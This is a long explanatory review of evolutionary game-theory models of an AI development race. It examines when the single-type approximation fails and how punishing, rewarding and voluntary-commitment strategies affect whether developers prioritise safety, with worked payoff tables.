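Fudenberg and Imhof proved that the single-type method is exact only in the limit where exploration vanishes. Only exploration can disturb a population of one type. If exploration has a small probability ε, the share of time with two types present is proportional to ε, and the share with three or more is smaller still, so the population spends almost all its time with a single type. Interactions among three types therefore don't affect the limit, even if the types would replace one another in a cycle. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, gave another proof and extended the result to a wider class of processes.

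The theorem applies to a fixed population size as exploration approaches zero, but it does not establish how small exploration must be for the approximation to be accurate. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) answered this for two types in *How small are small mutation rates?*. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate long-run distributions over all population states. This measure ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to one, when they do not overlap.

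For most games, μ must be below about 1/(N ln N), the limit already given. But if each type can invade the other, μ must be below a limit of the order of e^(−N)/√N. This lowers the limit from about 0.2% to about 4 × 10^−45 with 100 developers, and from 12% to 0.3% with five.

The second limit is so strict because a stable mixture lasts a very long time. Another developer will almost certainly experiment before chance eliminates either type.

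Wu and colleagues' expressions give only orders of magnitude. Even if payoffs had no influence, a population of 100 with an exploration rate of 0.2% would be mixed about 60% of the time. The rate would have to be about 0.01% for the population to be mixed only 5% of the time. The 5% exploration rate fitted to human play is far too high for the method to be reliable in a population of that size.

In the early race at p_r = 0.6, the single-type method with 100 developers and β = 0.01 predicts an all-unsafe population practically all of the time, while the equation with 5% exploration leaves 16% of developers safe. The single-type method still identifies the winning type correctly, so this error may not matter much.

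### The mixture that disappears from the results

The error can be much worse in the late race. With detection at 30% and p_r = 0.35, 58% of developers are safe in the stable mixture, but the single-type method has no state that can represent this mixture.

Selection is so weak at the race papers' β of 0.1 that payoffs hardly matter in this race. Wu and colleagues note that the looser limit of 1/(N ln N) applies to every game when selection is this weak. Exploration at 5% would outweigh the payoffs and leave the population almost exactly half safe and half unsafe.

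Suppose instead that β = 10. This is less extreme than it sounds, since a developer copies a rival earning 0.1 more, or about 10% more in this race, with a probability of 73%. For 100 developers, the single-type method now gives odds of about 300 million to one in favour of the all-safe state, from which a reader would conclude that the industry had solved its safety problem.

In the model itself, an unsafe newcomer in an all-safe population has about a 60% chance of establishing its strategy. If it does, the population moves to the mixture and stays there for around 60 billion comparisons. That is about 50 million years if each of the 100 developers makes one comparison a month. The method's answer would be right only if developers experimented so rarely that the mixture usually ended before the next experiment. At any realistic exploration rate, about 42% of developers would be unsafe at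 any given time.

The race papers' long-run shares for the late race are therefore least reliable at risk levels where each type can invade the other. A simple check before using the method is whether T > R and S > P for any pair of types. If so, the population may spend most of its time in a state that the method leaves out.

### Tracking every composition

The alternative is to give the Markov chain a state for every possible composition of the population, such as 58 safe and 42 unsafe developers. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, do this for populations of 50. Their chain changes one developer at a time. If n_i of N developers use strategy i and n_j use strategy j, the chance that the next step moves a developer from i to j is

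(n_i/N) × [μ/(m − 1) + (1 − μ)(n_j/N) × the Fermi copying probability],

where m is the number of strategies. The first factor is the chance that the developer up for revision uses i. Inside the brackets, the first term covers exploration, with each of the other m − 1 strategies equally likely, and the second covers meeting a developer of type j and copying it.

The long-run distribution gives the probability of each possible state of the population, and these probabilities stay the same after a further step. It shows how often the population is mixed and in what proportions, so it distinguishes a lasting mixture from an alternation between extremes. Foster and colleagues point out that this distribution is well defined under the Fermi rule only if the exploration rate is above zero.

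The drawback is that there are many states, one for each way to divide N developers among m strategies, for a total of (N + m − 1)! / [N!(m − 1)!].

| Strategies | States with 5 developers | States with 100 developers | States in the single-type method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 101 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 5,151 | 3 |
| 4 | 56 | 176,851 | 4 |
| 5 | 126 | 4,598,126 | 5 |
| 6 | 252 | 96,560,646 | 6 |

Only one developer changes at a time, so most direct moves between states are impossible, which saves a lot of memory. An ordinary computer can handle four types and 100 developers. With six types, simulating the population for a long time and recording the states it visits is usually more practical. For a race among five leading labs, the full chain is tiny, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

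The full chain's results, like those of the single-type method, depend on which types are included. Two of the three types in Han, Duong and Perc's model cooperate. When selection is very weak, all three become about equally common, so cooperation is close to two thirds even when the model's incentives have no effect. In the early race with p_r = 0.6, β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, adding a second safe type that earns the same as always-safe developers would raise the combined safe share from 16% to about 23%.

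With three or more types, the amount of exploration can change which type is most common. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) found that, under weak selection, the condition for a type to be more common than average depends on whether mutation (exploration) is rare or frequent. At intermediate mutation rates, the condition is a weighted combination of the two.

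*Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) gives an example with punishers in a game where group members can contribute to a common good. When exploration is rare, cooperation and punishment can last only if people are free to stay out of the game. With moderate exploration, cooperation can reach high levels even when everyone has to take part.

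## Developers who punish unsafe rivals

An always-safe developer that meets an unsafe rival falls behind and loses the prize. Han and colleagues therefore added a third type to the early race, the punisher (PS), which also plays SAFE in every round but slows down any rival that has played UNSAFE. A company might do this by reporting the rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge with it. Punishing takes effort, so the punisher slows down too.

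### What punishment does to a race

Punishment begins in the round after the unsafe move. It reduces the rival's speed by s_β and the punisher's by s_α. (The β in s_β is unrelated to selection intensity.) The reductions do not accumulate, so for the rest of the race an always-unsafe rival moves at s − s_β and the punisher at 1 − s_α.

In the usual example, where s = 1.5, setting both reductions to 1 slows the unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5 and stops the punisher altogether. This is drastic, since few companies could slow a competitor by two thirds through complaints.

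The unsafe developer still wins, but the race lasts 198 rounds instead of 67, because it covers 1.5 steps in the first round and needs 197 more rounds for the other 98.5. This lowers the value of the prize from about 150 per round to about 50. With market income, which all goes to the unsafe developer once the punisher has stopped, its average payoff is 54.5 before accounting for the risk of a setback. The punisher earns 0.6 in the first round, then has no income and loses 1 per round to the safety cost, for an average of −0.99.

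| Developer | With an AS rival | With an AU rival | With a PS rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| AU | 152.4(1 − p_r) | 77(1 − p_r) | 54.5(1 − p_r) |
| PS | 51 | −0.99 | 51 |

These and the other worked figures are again calculations from the published formulas.

An unsafe newcomer among punishers earns less than they do unless p_r is below about 0.06. Punishers can therefore defend a safe population at almost any level of risk, but they are very bad at creating one, because a lone punisher among unsafe developers earns a negative payoff.

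### How strong must punishment be?

Suppose that the two reductions are equal and smaller than s, so that the unsafe developer keeps moving. It covers s steps in the first round and the remaining W − s at speed s − s_α. The race therefore lasts

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. In an early race only the prize matters. Two punishers earn B/(2W) each, a punisher with an unsafe rival earns roughly nothing, an unsafe developer with a punisher earns (1 − p_r)B/r, and two unsafe developers earn (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. The punisher is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more against an even mix of the two types, if

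B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)[sB/(2W) + B/r].

Dividing by B/(2W) gives 1 > (1 − p_r)(s + 2W/r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The formula gives the right answers at both extremes. With no punishment, r is W/s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), the same as for always-safe developers. As the reduction approaches s, the race lengthens without limit, 2W/r approaches zero and the threshold falls toward 1 − 1/s. Punishers then have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, the range of risks in which developers would be better off if all were safe but unsafe development prevails.

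| Reduction in both speeds | Length of the race in rounds | PS is risk-dominant over AU if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | Endless | 0.33 |

Keeping the small market terms and the safety cost changes the threshold for a reduction of 1 from 0.60 to 0.62.

Han and colleagues' formula has 2Wr where it should have 2W/r, in both the preprint and the journal version. This must be a slip, because the line before it leads to 2W/r, and the printed version would put the threshold for a reduction of 1 at 0.99997, so punishing would be worse than doing nothing. They also say that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet, when it actually makes it harder. A longer race makes it easier, so their conclusion that punishers should slow their rivals as much as possible is still correct.

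#### Winning late

The unsafe developer still wins under this kind of punishment. Punishment works only because the model averages payoffs per round, which makes winning after 198 rounds worth about a third as much as winning after 67. If payoffs were added up over the whole race instead, an unsafe developer would earn about 10,160 against an always-safe rival and 10,790 against a punisher, before the risk of a setback. Punishment would then slightly raise the unsafe developer's payoff, because that developer would have the market to itself for longer.

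Equal-effect punishment therefore depends entirely on the assumption that time is worth money, unless it is strong enough to halt the race.

### Free-riding on the punishers

When there are no unsafe developers, punishers and always-safe developers both play SAFE and earn 51. Because their payoffs are equal, their shares of the population change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

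When unsafe developers are present, always-safe developers do slightly better than punishers. They benefit from the punishers' work, because punishment makes unsafe development less profitable and so less attractive to copy, but they pay nothing towards it. Game theorists call this second-order free-riding. (Ordinary free-riders let others bear the cost of cooperating, while second-order free-riders cooperate but let others bear the cost of punishing.)

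With one unsafe developer among 100 in this race, an always-safe developer who free-rides on the punishers earns only about 0.016 more per round than a punisher does. The unsafe rival takes the prize from either of them, so a punisher loses very little by slowing down. Drift endangers the punishers much more than the payoff they lose by punishing.

Drift can let unsafe development return if it makes punishers too rare. Let y be the share of punishers among safe developers. A lone unsafe newcomer earns (1 − p_r)[152.4(1 − y) + 54.5y] on average. At p_r = 0.65 this is 53.3 − 34.3y, which is less than the 51 its safe rivals earn if y is above about 0.07. The newcomer's strategy therefore fails to spread when more than about 7% of safe developers are punishers, but others copy it when the share is lower.

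| Setback probability p_r | Share of punishers needed to keep AU out | Chance that one AS newcomer opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 0.65 | 7% | 1.1% |

The last column is for a population of 100 punishers, one of whom stops punishing. Under neutral drift, the number of non-punishers has a probability of 1/k of growing from one to k before falling back to zero. At p_r = 0.65 it has to reach 94, so the chance is about 1 in 94. That chance is small each time a developer stops punishing, but nothing pulls the population back towards punishing, so the number eventually drifts that high.

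Above p_r = 0.665, as before, an unsafe newcomer can take over only by luck, even if nobody punishes.

Mistaken accusations would hurt punishers further. Han and colleagues leave errors to future work, but for a rough estimate, suppose that each punisher wrongly accuses a safe rival in 5% of rounds and that each accusation stops both developers for one round. Two punishers then earn about 46 each, while an always-safe developer paired with a punisher earns about 48, because only one of the two makes false accusations. Always-safe newcomers would therefore spread through a population of punishers by imitation as well as drift.

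#### How much punishers help in the long run

The three types can form a cycle because unsafe developers can invade an always-safe population in much of the dilemma zone. Punishers replace unsafe developers, always-safe developers replace punishers by drift, and unsafe developers replace always-safe ones. Han and colleagues find this cycle in the part of the dilemma zone where punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe developers.

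However, a cycle can spend much more time in some states than in others. The next table shows results from the single-type method for 100 developers, with β = 0.01 and both speed reductions equal to 1.

| Setback probability p_r | Punisher newcomers needed to overturn all-unsafe | Time all-unsafe without punishers | Time all-unsafe with punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 23,000 | Over 99.99% | 99% |
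| 0.70 | 4,800 | 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 1,200 | 96% | 49% |
| 0.80 | 370 | 8% | 1% |

Punishers (PS) are risk-dominant against always-unsafe developers (AU) from p_r = 0.62, but at p_r = 0.7 the population is still unsafe nearly all the time. Risk dominance compares only PS and AU, so it leaves out the route back to AU through always-safe developers (AS). At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe newcomer has about one chance in 700,000 of taking over a population of punishers, but one in 60 of taking over a population of always-safe developers.

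At 0.75, punishment cuts the share of time the population spends unsafe roughly in half. It helps mainly because punishers give an unsafe population a better route to safety than always-safe developers do.

### Cheap punishment and over-regulation

So far the punisher has slowed itself as much as its rival. Han and colleagues also vary the two effects separately, and the results depend on who wins the race afterwards. After the first round the unsafe developer moves at s − s_β and the punisher at 1 − s_α. The punisher overtakes if it is now clearly faster, which requires

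s_β − s_α > s − 1.

For s = 1.5, punishment has to reduce the rival's speed by at least 0.5 more than it reduces the punisher's. The exact condition is very slightly stricter because the unsafe developer has a lead from the first round.

Short of that point, the amount of speed the punisher loses hardly matters. With s_β = 1, reducing s_α from 1 to 0.6 lowers the risk-dominance threshold only from 0.62 to 0.60, because the punisher loses the prize either way. Han and colleagues note that this differs from standard models of cooperation, where punishment helps only if it is highly efficient. In the race, even very inefficient punishment can make developers safer.

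Past that point the punisher wins the whole prize. Reducing s_α further, from 0.6 to 0.4, makes PS risk-dominant at every level of risk, including zero.

For example, let s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1. The punisher now moves at 0.7 and its unsafe rival at 0.5, so the punisher finishes after about 142 rounds and earns 71.5 per round. Against a safe rival it would earn 51, because the two would share the prize. The unsafe developer earns only about 1.7. Punishing an unsafe rival is so profitable here that developers are no longer tempted to free-ride.

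But punishers now also replace unsafe developers where the model counts unsafe development as beneficial. At p_r = 0.1, developers earn 69.3 each if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe. A lone punisher among unsafe developers earns 71.5, so others copy it. As punishers spread, they meet fewer unsafe rivals to beat, and their payoff falls towards 51. By calculation, with 100 developers and β = 0.01, the population is all-unsafe only about 12% of the time, whereas without punishers it is almost always all-unsafe.

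Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Their results for the three zones are as follows.

- In the compliance zone, where safety prevails anyway, punishment changes little, and always-safe developers and punishers share the population.
- In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe development, especially if it costs the punisher little and the rival a lot.
- In the innovation zone, where risk is low and all-unsafe development pays best, the same cheap and strong punishment suppresses it.

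One remedy is to punish only when the risk is high. Han and colleagues suggest strong sanctions for technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology. They point out that data on the risks of AI may arrive only after people have adopted it widely, when it is harder to control. If the risk is unknown, they consider it safer to reward safe developers than to punish unsafe ones.

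"Over-regulation" is a slightly odd name for what happens in this example, because there is no regulator and the punishers do well by slowing a rival to win a prize they would otherwise have lost. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies could slow competitors for bad reasons, for instance with cyber-attacks, but in their model only safe developers can slow a rival, and only an unsafe one. Real companies would have an incentive to accuse a faster rival of being unsafe whether or not it was.

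Badly designed minimum safety requirements can also make an AI system less safe overall, according to *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026). The paper models a company that builds general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. Under such requirements, the builder can invest less in safety because the law obliges the adapter to do the work. Better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off. This free-riding is between partners in a supply chain rather than rivals in a race, but it shows that lighter regulation is not automatically the cautious choice.

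### Voluntary commitments

Later in 2021, the same four researchers proposed a way to keep the benefits of punishment without over-regulation. In the model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree before a race that both will play SAFE. The agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that breaks the agreement can be punished, but one that refuses it may play UNSAFE without penalty.

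Their model has five types.

| Type | Commits? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the rival also commits, otherwise UNSAFE; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE, so it breaks its promise |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE, but openly |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a committed rival that plays UNSAFE |

AS-in and PS therefore play SAFE only under an agreement, and race as fast as they can against anyone who refuses one.

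#### Why the right type wins

This willingness to race is what makes the scheme work. When a punisher meets an openly unsafe developer, there is no agreement, both play UNSAFE, and both earn 77(1 − p_r) in the example. Two openly unsafe developers also earn 77(1 − p_r), while two punishers earn 51. An openly unsafe developer thus earns 77(1 − p_r) whichever of the two types it meets, and a punisher earns the same except when it meets another punisher. The better type is simply the one for which

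51 or 77(1 − p_r)

is larger. This is exactly the comparison between all-safe and all-unsafe development. If p_r is below 0.338, openly unsafe developers spread, and if it is above, punishers do. Imitation now leads to the outcome that is better for the developers as a group, and nobody outside the race needs to know the value of p_r.

A punisher also no longer has to take a loss while it is rare. In the earlier model at p_r = 0.7, a lone punisher had a 1 in 4,800 chance of converting a population of unsafe developers. Among openly unsafe developers, its chance is about 1 in 25, because it initially earns as much as they do and earns more as soon as another punisher appears.

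The remaining problem is dishonest developers (AU-in), who promise to be safe but act unsafely. They exploit AS-in just as AU exploits AS in the basic race. AS-in developers are second-order free-riders, because they keep their promises but leave punishment to others. They earn the same as punishers (PS) when nobody cheats, so they can replace PS by drift and leave the population open to cheats. Once every developer cheats, promises are worthless, and AU-in and AU-out earn the same against each other. The population can then drift to AU-out, whose developers are openly unsafe, after which punishers can return.

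The next table shows the effect of each part of the scheme separately, for p_r = 0.7, 100 developers, β = 0.01, both speed reductions equal to 1 and no cost of committing.

| Types in the population | Time all-unsafe in the long run |
|---|---|
| AS and AU | 99.99% |
| AS, AU and PS without commitments | 96% |
| The four commitment types other than PS, with no punishment | 71% |
| All five commitment types | 41% |

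AU-in, the cheats, account for nearly all of the unsafe time in the last row. Commitments help here even if nobody enforces them, because committed developers can recognise each other and stop racing. But at lower risks, such as p_r = 0.6, cheats do better than the honest developers they exploit, and if selection is strong they take over almost completely unless someone punishes them.

#### Results by zone

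Han and colleagues use a selection intensity of 1, much stronger than in the table, and compare punishment that does less harm to the punisher (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) with punishment that does more (s_α = s_β = 1). In both cases, AU-out prevails in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the upper part and the compliance zone. They report similar results at intensities of 0.1 and 10.

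Compared with punishing every unsafe developer, commitments prevent over-regulation when punishment harms its target a lot and the punisher little. When punishment harms the punisher a lot, commitments reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Some developers who break their commitments survive in that case, so the researchers stress that developers need an effective way to punish broken commitments, perhaps by damaging the offender's public reputation.

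The success of AS-out at high risk is surprising, because committed developers race against it and take the prize. A recalculation from the stated rules, with no cost of committing, favours PS and AS-in instead. This makes little difference to safety, because all three types play SAFE with their own kind, and a safe population facing a 90% risk of setbacks would practically never become unsafe at such a high selection intensity.

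#### Letting an institution punish

A government or international body can punish developers instead. This version of the model has no PS type, and the institution slows any developer that breaks an agreement. Developers no longer sacrifice anything to punish rivals, so they have no reason to free-ride on each other's efforts.

Han and colleagues compare punishing only broken commitments with punishing all unsafe development. An institution that reduces the speed of every unsafe developer by 1 makes developers safer in the dilemma zone but suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone. A reduction of 0.5 causes less over-regulation but improves safety less in the dilemma zone. Punishing only broken commitments makes developers safer in the dilemma zone and preserves the outcomes the researchers want in the other two zones.

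The model leaves out the institution's cost and assumes that the institution catches every developer that cheats. The institution also needs authority over every developer that makes a commitment. Because an AI race can be global, Han and colleagues expect that the institution would need to be international.

They distinguish their proposal from "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and other standards that governments cannot directly enforce. Developers would be free to stay out, but those who joined would face penalties for cheating. The safety accord that AI developers signed at the White House in September 2026 shares only the voluntary part of this design. It provides for independent audits but, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, creates no legally binding rules.

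#### What a commitment costs

Committing may itself lower a developer's payoff, because the developer gives up some of its options. Han and colleagues include a cost ε per round for this but do not report how the results change as ε varies. The effect depends on when developers incur this cost.

If punishers pay the commitment cost ε only once both sides have agreed, it matters little. Two punishers earn 51 − ε, so the risk above which they outperform openly unsafe developers rises by about 1.3 percentage points for each unit of ε. At ε = 1, when committing costs as much as safety, the threshold rises from 0.338 to 0.351.

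If developers pay a cost ε just for being ready to commit, a lone punisher among openly unsafe developers earns ε less than they do, instead of the same amount. This creates a tipping point. At p_r = 0.6, a meeting between two punishers is worth 20.2 more than one between two unsafe developers, so punishers earn more only when their share of the population is above ε/20.2, or about 5% for ε = 1 and 25% for ε = 5. A government that wanted such a scheme to spread could therefore help by paying the early costs of joining, such as legal work and audits, until enough developers had signed up.

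### Beneficial for whom?

Over-regulation is a problem only if the risk-taking that it prevents is worth having, and the model judges this by the developers' own payoffs.

Han and colleagues defend this by contrasting AI with climate change, where everyone shares the danger. They argue that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone. A recent review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), similarly suggests that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are generally less likely to cause an unintended catastrophe for the countries that own them.

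Even if this is right, it does not justify excluding outsiders from the calculation, because users are outsiders too, and a danger that affects developers first may still affect everyone else later.

To generalise the earlier extension with harm to outsiders, suppose that every setback costs them h times as much as it costs the unsafe developer. All-unsafe development is then worth 77[1 − (1 + h)p_r] per developer to society as a whole, and all-safe development is better if

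p_r > 0.338/(1 + h).

This gives the earlier threshold of 0.169 for h = 1, and 0.034 if outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer. In the over-regulation example with p_r = 0.1, suppressing unsafe development is beneficial when h is above about 2.4. If outsiders also benefited from faster progress, the threshold would rise again.

The ranking of the two policies can therefore reverse. When h = 1 and p_r = 0.25, openly unsafe developers earn about 58, more than the 51 that committed ones earn together, so unsafe developers prevail under voluntary commitments. But all-unsafe development is worth only 38.5 once the harm to outsiders is counted, so punishing every unsafe developer would give the better result. The freedom to opt out causes this harm, although it also makes commitments attractive when setbacks are private.

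Commitments also depend on developers learning the true risk from each other's results. If setbacks come long after the profits, developers will refuse to commit even at levels of risk where committing is in their own interest.

In principle, a government could correct the incentives by making developers pay for the harm they do to others. Unsafe developers would then earn 77[1 − (1 + h)p_r], and imitation would favour commitments exactly where safety was better for society. But in this model a setback takes everything the developer has earned, leaving it nothing to pay with. The developer would have to pay in advance, for example through compulsory insurance, and an insurer would need an estimate of p_r, which the commitment scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

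## Developers who reward safe rivals, and what a cycle means

A developer could help careful rivals instead of hindering reckless ones. Han and colleagues model this with a rewarder (RS), which plays SAFE in every round and helps a rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, only if the rival has just played SAFE. The reward raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers the rewarder's own speed by s_α.

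### What rewarding does to a race

As an example of strong rewards, Han and colleagues use s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3. With the usual values for everything else, the average payoffs per round are as follows. (These and the other worked figures are again calculations from the published formulas.)

| Developer | With an AS rival | With an AU rival | With an RS rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
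| AU | 152.4(1 − p_r) | 77(1 − p_r) | 152.4(1 − p_r) |
| RS | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

The payoffs between AS and AU are those of the basic race. A rewarder gives nothing to an unsafe rival, so against one it loses the prize and earns 0.6, just as an always-safe developer does. The unsafe rival earns the same amount against a rewarder as against an always-safe developer.

When an always-safe developer meets a rewarder, the help raises its speed to 1 + 3 = 4. It finishes in 25 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth B(1 + s_β)/W = 400 per round. It also earns 1 per round from the market. The rewarder's speed is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its project goes backwards and it earns only the market income of 1.

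Two rewarders help each other, so both move at a speed of 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5. They finish together after 40 rounds and split the prize, so each earns B(1 + s_β − s_α)/(2W) = 125 per round, plus 1 from the market. The formula holds only if their speed is positive. If helping slowed them so much that it wasn't, neither would finish and each would earn only the 1 from the market.

Rewarders who meet each other are therefore safe and faster than unsafe developers, whose speed is 1.5. A population of rewarders earns 126 per developer, while an all-unsafe one earns at most 77, even with no risk of a setback. The three zones leave out this possibility because they compare all-unsafe development only with all-AS development. If rewards are this efficient, developers as a group do best when they help each other at every level of risk, including in the innovation zone.

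As with punishment, the results depend heavily on averaging payoffs per round. If payoffs were instead added up over the whole race, two rewarders would earn 5,040 each and two always-safe developers would earn 5,100 each, so finishing early would bring no benefit.

### Rare but useful

Rewarders have a worse free-rider problem than punishers. An always-safe developer earns 50 more than a rewarder when the rival is always safe, 275 more when the rival is a rewarder, and the same when the rival is unsafe, so it does better in any population that contains other safe developers. This holds for any size of reward, because the always-safe developer accepts help without giving any.

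Against unsafe developers, however, rewarders can do better than always-safe ones, because they earn so much when they meet each other. Dropping the small market terms, RS is risk-dominant over AU if

(1 + s_β − s_α)B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

which gives

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

In the example, the risk threshold is 0.44, or 0.45 with the market terms included, compared with 0.78 for always-safe developers. If a reward slows the giver as much as it speeds up the receiver, the two thresholds are the same, so rewards can lower the threshold only if the receiver's gain in speed, s_β, exceeds the giver's loss, s_α.

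Han and colleagues find a cycle in the part of the dilemma zone above the rewarders' threshold. Unsafe developers replace always-safe ones, rewarders replace unsafe developers, and always-safe developers replace rewarders. They observe that rewarders stay rare throughout but act as a catalyst for safety.

Under the single-type method, with p_r = 0.75, 100 developers and β = 0.01, a lone always-safe developer has about one chance in 12,600 of converting an unsafe population, while a lone rewarder has one in 130. Once everyone is a rewarder, the next always-safe newcomer has a 94% chance of taking over. The population is therefore all rewarders only 0.2% of the time, but without that brief stage it would seldom leave the unsafe state.

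The next table compares these rewarders with punishers who use the same values of s_α and s_β.

| p_r | RS newcomers needed to overturn all-unsafe | Time all-unsafe with AS and AU only | With rewarders added | With punishers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3,800 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 330 | 99.99% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 130 | 96% | 20% | 31% |

At p_r = 0.6 the arrows form the same cycle as at 0.75, yet the population is unsafe almost all of the time.

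### Could imitation complete the cycle without luck?

Under the replicator equation, a few rewarders cannot spread in a population of unsafe developers at p_r = 0.6. On average, a rewarder earns 126y + 0.6(1 − y) and an unsafe developer earns 60.96y + 30.8(1 − y), where y is the share of rewarders. These are equal at y = 0.32, so about 32% of developers must become rewarders before imitation favours them. In a group of 100, the number of rewarders would have to rise by chance from one to about 32 while imitation favours unsafe developers.

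A lone rewarder among unsafe developers earns no more than a lone always-safe developer, so it too can invade only if p_r is above 0.992, well beyond the dilemma zone. The all-unsafe state is therefore locally stable throughout the zone, and a population there can move from AU to RS only by chance. The same is true of the move from AS to AU when p_r is above 0.665.

There is also a more general reason why the replicator equation cannot produce this cycle. The ratio of always-safe developers to rewarders grows at a relative rate of k(π_AS − π_RS), which is never negative, so the ratio never falls. A complete cycle would require it to fall as rewarders returned. At p_r = 0.6, even a population that starts with 90% rewarders ends up unsafe if all three types are present. Always-safe developers displace the rewarders, then unsafe developers displace the always-safe ones, and the rewarders do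 not return.

Cycles driven by chance are well known in finite populations. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who abandons it alone does worse. The population nevertheless moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and it could spend nearly all of its time at tit-for-tat.

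The finite model does predict such a cycle, but the cycle gives little indication of when the next step will happen. In the reward example, an industry stuck in the unsafe state at p_r = 0.6 would wait about 300 years for rewarders to take over if one developer a month tried rewarding.

### True rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A population game has the same kind of cycle if each type can invade the next when rare. Imitation then drives every step, and the mix of types keeps changing even in an infinitely large population.

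*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives an example with cooperators, defectors and "loners", who stay out of a group project for a modest fixed payoff. Defectors do well among cooperators, and loners do well among defectors. Once most people are loners, the few remaining groups are small enough for cooperation to be worthwhile again.

What happens in the long run depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose a win pays g, a loss costs l and a tie pays nothing, and let x, y and z be the shares of the three types. The product xyz is largest when each share is one third, and it is zero when any type is missing. Under the replicator equation it changes at the rate

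k(g − l) × xyz × [1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)].

The term in square brackets is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else. If wins exceed losses, the product grows and the population spirals inwards to a stable mixture. If losses exceed wins, the population spirals outwards and gets ever closer to having only one type at a time. If wins and losses are equal, the population circles forever.

*Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) restates this condition and examines how it changes if being rare is a handicap, as when animals struggle to find mates. A strong enough handicap can make the mixture unstable even when wins slightly exceed losses.

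For unequal payoffs, *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives a similar rule. Each of the three steps has a gain, which is how much more a rare newcomer earns than the residents, and a loss, which is how much less the displaced type earns than its successors once it is rare. The population spirals inwards if the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses, and outwards if it is smaller.

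In the reward example at p_r = 0.6, an unsafe newcomer among always-safe developers gains about 10, and an always-safe newcomer among rewarders gains 275. But a rewarder among unsafe developers earns 30.2 less than they do, so the rule does not apply.

Three types can also coexist stably without a cycle, for example when every pair forms a stable mixture that the third type can invade. The early race with AS, AU and RS cannot meet this condition, because no two of these types form a stable mixture.

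#### Testing the spiral on people

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues tested the theory with 360 students in San Diego (*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, 2015). The students played 100 rounds in groups of 12, each against all the others. A loss earned 0 points, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4 depending on the group. Compared with a tie, a win therefore gained less than, as much as or more than a loss took away. In all three versions, the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to choose at random.

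When a win earned 1.1 points, nine of the ten groups stayed further from an even split than the range expected from random play. In the other two versions, 19 of 20 groups were within that range. Among students who learned only their own payoff and the group average, those who had done better than average were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat their choice. Their groups also cycled in the predicted direction, with more people playing rock after a round when many had played scissors.

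This is good evidence that imitation-like rules can predict behaviour that the Nash equilibrium misses. It supports the theory of true cycles, but not the waiting times in a cycle that depends on rare jumps.

#### Chance in a true cycle

Finite populations can lose types even when the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture. Random changes push the population away from the mixture, and in a small population they can outweigh the spiral back towards it. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) calculates the population size at which the two effects balance. If a loss lowers payoff by 0.8 times as much as a win raises it, and selection intensity is 0.5 on a scale from zero to one, this size is 210 when copying depends linearly on the payoff gap and 422 under a version of the Moran process.

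In smaller populations, one type will probably take over fairly soon. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) describes a class of models in which the average time until only one type remains is proportional to population size. If the types displace each other at different rates, the survivor is most likely to be the one that displaces the type it beats most slowly, a result known as the "law of the weakest".

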